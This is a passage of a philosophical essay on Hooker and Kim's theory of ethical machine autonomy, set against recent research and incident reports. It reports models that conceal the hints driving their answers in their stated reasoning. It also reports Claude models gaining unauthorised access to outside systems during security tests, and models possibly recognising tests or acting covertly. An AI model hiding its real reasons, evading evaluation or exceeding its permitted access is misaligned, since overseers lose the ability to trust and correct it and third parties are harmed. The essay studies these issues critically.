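A machine can make a bad reason look acceptable by dividing it into small pieces. Hooker and Kim describe a self-driving ambulance that may use its siren in emergencies. Using the siren to save time on routine trips would fail the generalisation principle, because if every ambulance did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens. But suppose the designer writes a separate rule for each route and each hour of the day. With twenty destinations, that makes

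20 × 19 × 24 = 9,120 rules.

Each rule applies so rarely that drivers would not change their behaviour even if every ambulance followed it. Every rule therefore passes the test, although together the rules produce the conduct that should fail it. Hooker and Kim reply that the test must apply to the true reason, saving time, in its full generality.

An engineer who reads 9,120 handwritten rules can probably see what they are for, but a neural network learns from examples and has no such list. Hooker and Kim regard the network's output as a cause of a robot's behaviour rather than a reason for it, so the robot would also have to generate reasons that people could test.

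In his earlier paper, Hooker suggested training a network "to concoct reasons for its output" and then testing those reasons. But a concocted reason could be coherent and ethical without having influenced the output. If a software fault had made the robot leave the dishes, its explanation about the rust would sound just as sensible.

### Whether models state their real reasons

Language models now produce something like the reasons Hooker wanted. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

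To test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

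A later result is more encouraging for people who read a model's thinking as well as its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of the cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its preliminary thinking but not in its answer. In 11.8 per cent, or about 1,240 cases, it did not acknowledge the hint in either. Someone who read both could therefore have found the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, compared with about 33 per cent for someone who read only the answer.

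The studies used different models, so their different results do not show that models became more honest. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that earlier experiments suggest faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A household robot, for example, might give its real reasons for skipping the dishes but misleading ones for breaking a vase.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The paper also found cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of the model's decision.

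It is less clear whether models recognise their own bad reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers asked models to judge their own earlier reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in each of the 13 answers that people had confirmed as faulty. The researchers took such results to suggest that the strongest models were aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, so it may just have judged the answers too strictly.

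Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a model's behaviour after part of its own reasoning with its behaviour after neutral filler. The content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect on what the model did. The effect looked larger in cruder tests because disrupting the format also changed the model's behaviour.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that fits Hooker's theory better than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible. Researchers change the facts the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. The household robot's owner could tell it that the mechanic has applied the coating. If rust was the real reason, the robot should now wash up. Developers could also use such tests to train models to give more faithful reasons. Passing would be good evidence about situations like the ones tested, but a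 fast machine matters most in situations nobody has tested.

### Evidence from Anthropic's models

The same behaviour can be acceptable for one reason and wrong for another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

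On Hooker's theory, the verdict depends on each model's action plan. A plan to break in *if this is an authorised exercise* seems coherent, because the exercise would still work if every tester did the same. A plan to break in whether or not the systems were real would override other people's plans, though the two plans could look identical from outside.

Anthropic had the transcripts but still had difficulty explaining the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

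The incidents were also hard to find. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other case as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 77 years to review the flagged ones, so people depend on one machine's judgement to learn what another was doing.

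Anthropic also assesses whether its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims or behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says it is "very unlikely" that the company has missed severe, pervasive misalignment. But it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often, and may be better at acting covertly, than Anthropic believes. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company raised its rating of the overall misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

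METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

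The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers' criticism is therefore hard to dismiss as hostile, and their agreement about the risk is only moderate evidence. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also judged the risk low, but said that Claude Opus 4 might reason in misaligned ways, almost by instinct, without evaluations revealing it.

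If a machine is too limited to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one does not show that it acts for good reasons. Hooker could fairly say that he never claimed today's models were truly autonomous, but then his theory does not justify leaving them unsupervised.

### Whether to call machines autonomous

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, would avoid the word "autonomy" in debates about artificial agents. The philosopher Deborah Johnson reserves moral autonomy for human beings because she thinks only they choose freely how to act. Tollon objects that this assumes a disputed theory of free will. He also finds engineers' use of the word misleading, because people prepare a system, run it, find an error and prepare it again, so its supposed independence is partly their work.

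He also worries that people will infer responsibility from autonomy. Suppose a military drone flies itself to a location that a person programmed, and kills civilians because the person chose the wrong place. The drone acted autonomously in a weak sense, but holding it morally responsible would be absurd.

Hooker can accept much of this. His theory does not require free will, since it allows an autonomous agent's behaviour to be entirely predictable, and he separates autonomy from responsibility even more sharply than Tollon does. He also has a good reply to the point that designers may choose a machine's goals, which is that many of our own goals come from nature and society.

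The practical objection is harder to answer, because most people who call a machine autonomous mean that it is independent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), for example, uses the word this way, as does California's law on driverless cars. Someone who hears that autonomous machines are ethical might therefore trust a machine that is merely independent. Hooker and Kim recognise this danger and want laws and standards to require both qualities together.

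### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people increase as they hand over more control. They distinguish five levels of AI agent. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. They call only the highest level fully autonomous, where the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set. They found no clear benefit in this level and many foreseeable harms, so they prefer agents that people still partly control.

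In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Hooker's best reply is that Mitchell and colleagues are criticising independence rather than autonomy, and that he too would fear an independent machine without ethics. He adds that a truly autonomous machine would not reprogram itself to escape its ethical principles, because doing so would be unethical. This is true by definition, but it offers no protection against a machine that only appears autonomous.

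The false alarm raises another problem for Hooker's principles, which test whether a machine's reasons fit together and whether its beliefs are rational but cannot ensure that its sensors are right. A machine could have coherent, ethical reasons for responding to an attack and still respond to one that was not happening. In 1980, people had another source of information and enough time to use it. A rule that let the machine act alone would have removed that advantage.

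Mitchell and colleagues' position is also compatible with fast emergency systems. An automatic brake has to act within a fraction of a second, but it doesn't have to write its own code. Speed may require people to give up approving a particular act, but it rarely requires them to let the machine change its own limits.

### Bryson on robots and accountability

In her 2026 talk *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes a political objection. She defines responsibility as something a society's moral agents assign to one another to uphold that society. Responsibility and trust both require the parties to be peers. Robots are not peers, because companies make them and can design them as they please. She thinks people should not trust powerful organisations either, but should build systems that hold those organisations to account. In her view, people's autonomy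 depends on their ability to enforce that accountability.

Bryson would also avoid Hooker's problem with obsolete robots. She argues that people are obliged to build AI to which they have no obligations. If a machine were unique and vulnerable because nobody had backed it up, she would treat this as bad design. She compares robots with parrots, which can take part in the moral life of a household but never in human law.

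Hooker responds to Bryson's earlier doubts about building autonomous machines by saying he claims only that they are the best kind, not that anyone should try to build them. He thinks obligations arise if people choose to deal with a machine as an agent. An owner who asks a robot for its reasons and relies on the answers cannot consistently treat it as a mere object when he wants to throw it away. The point about consistency is reasonable, but Bryson can answer that the owner should not start treating the robot as an agent.

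They also seem to disagree about transparency. Hooker calls a machine autonomous only if its reasons are visible. Bryson reports a pilot study in which making a robot more transparent helped people understand it but made it seem less autonomous and more under human control. Hooker could say that the participants were judging the robot's independence, and that understanding how a machine works does not stop it from acting for reasons. The study is too preliminary to settle much, but it suggests that ordinary people do not use "autonomous" as Hooker does.

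Hooker replies that incentives can serve the purpose of accountability without requiring machines to be peers. Strict liability gives a manufacturer a reason to build safer robots, whoever or whatever is to blame for a particular accident. But this reply concedes much to Bryson, because someone still has to identify the manufacturer, prove the harm and make the manufacturer pay. Hooker can do without responsibility as a philosophical idea only if the institutions that do this keep working.

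Suppose a household robot always behaved well, but its manufacturer could change its goals overnight, and its owner could neither refuse the change nor get an explanation. By Marina Oshana's standard of actual power over one's own life, good treatment would not be enough to make the owner self-governing.
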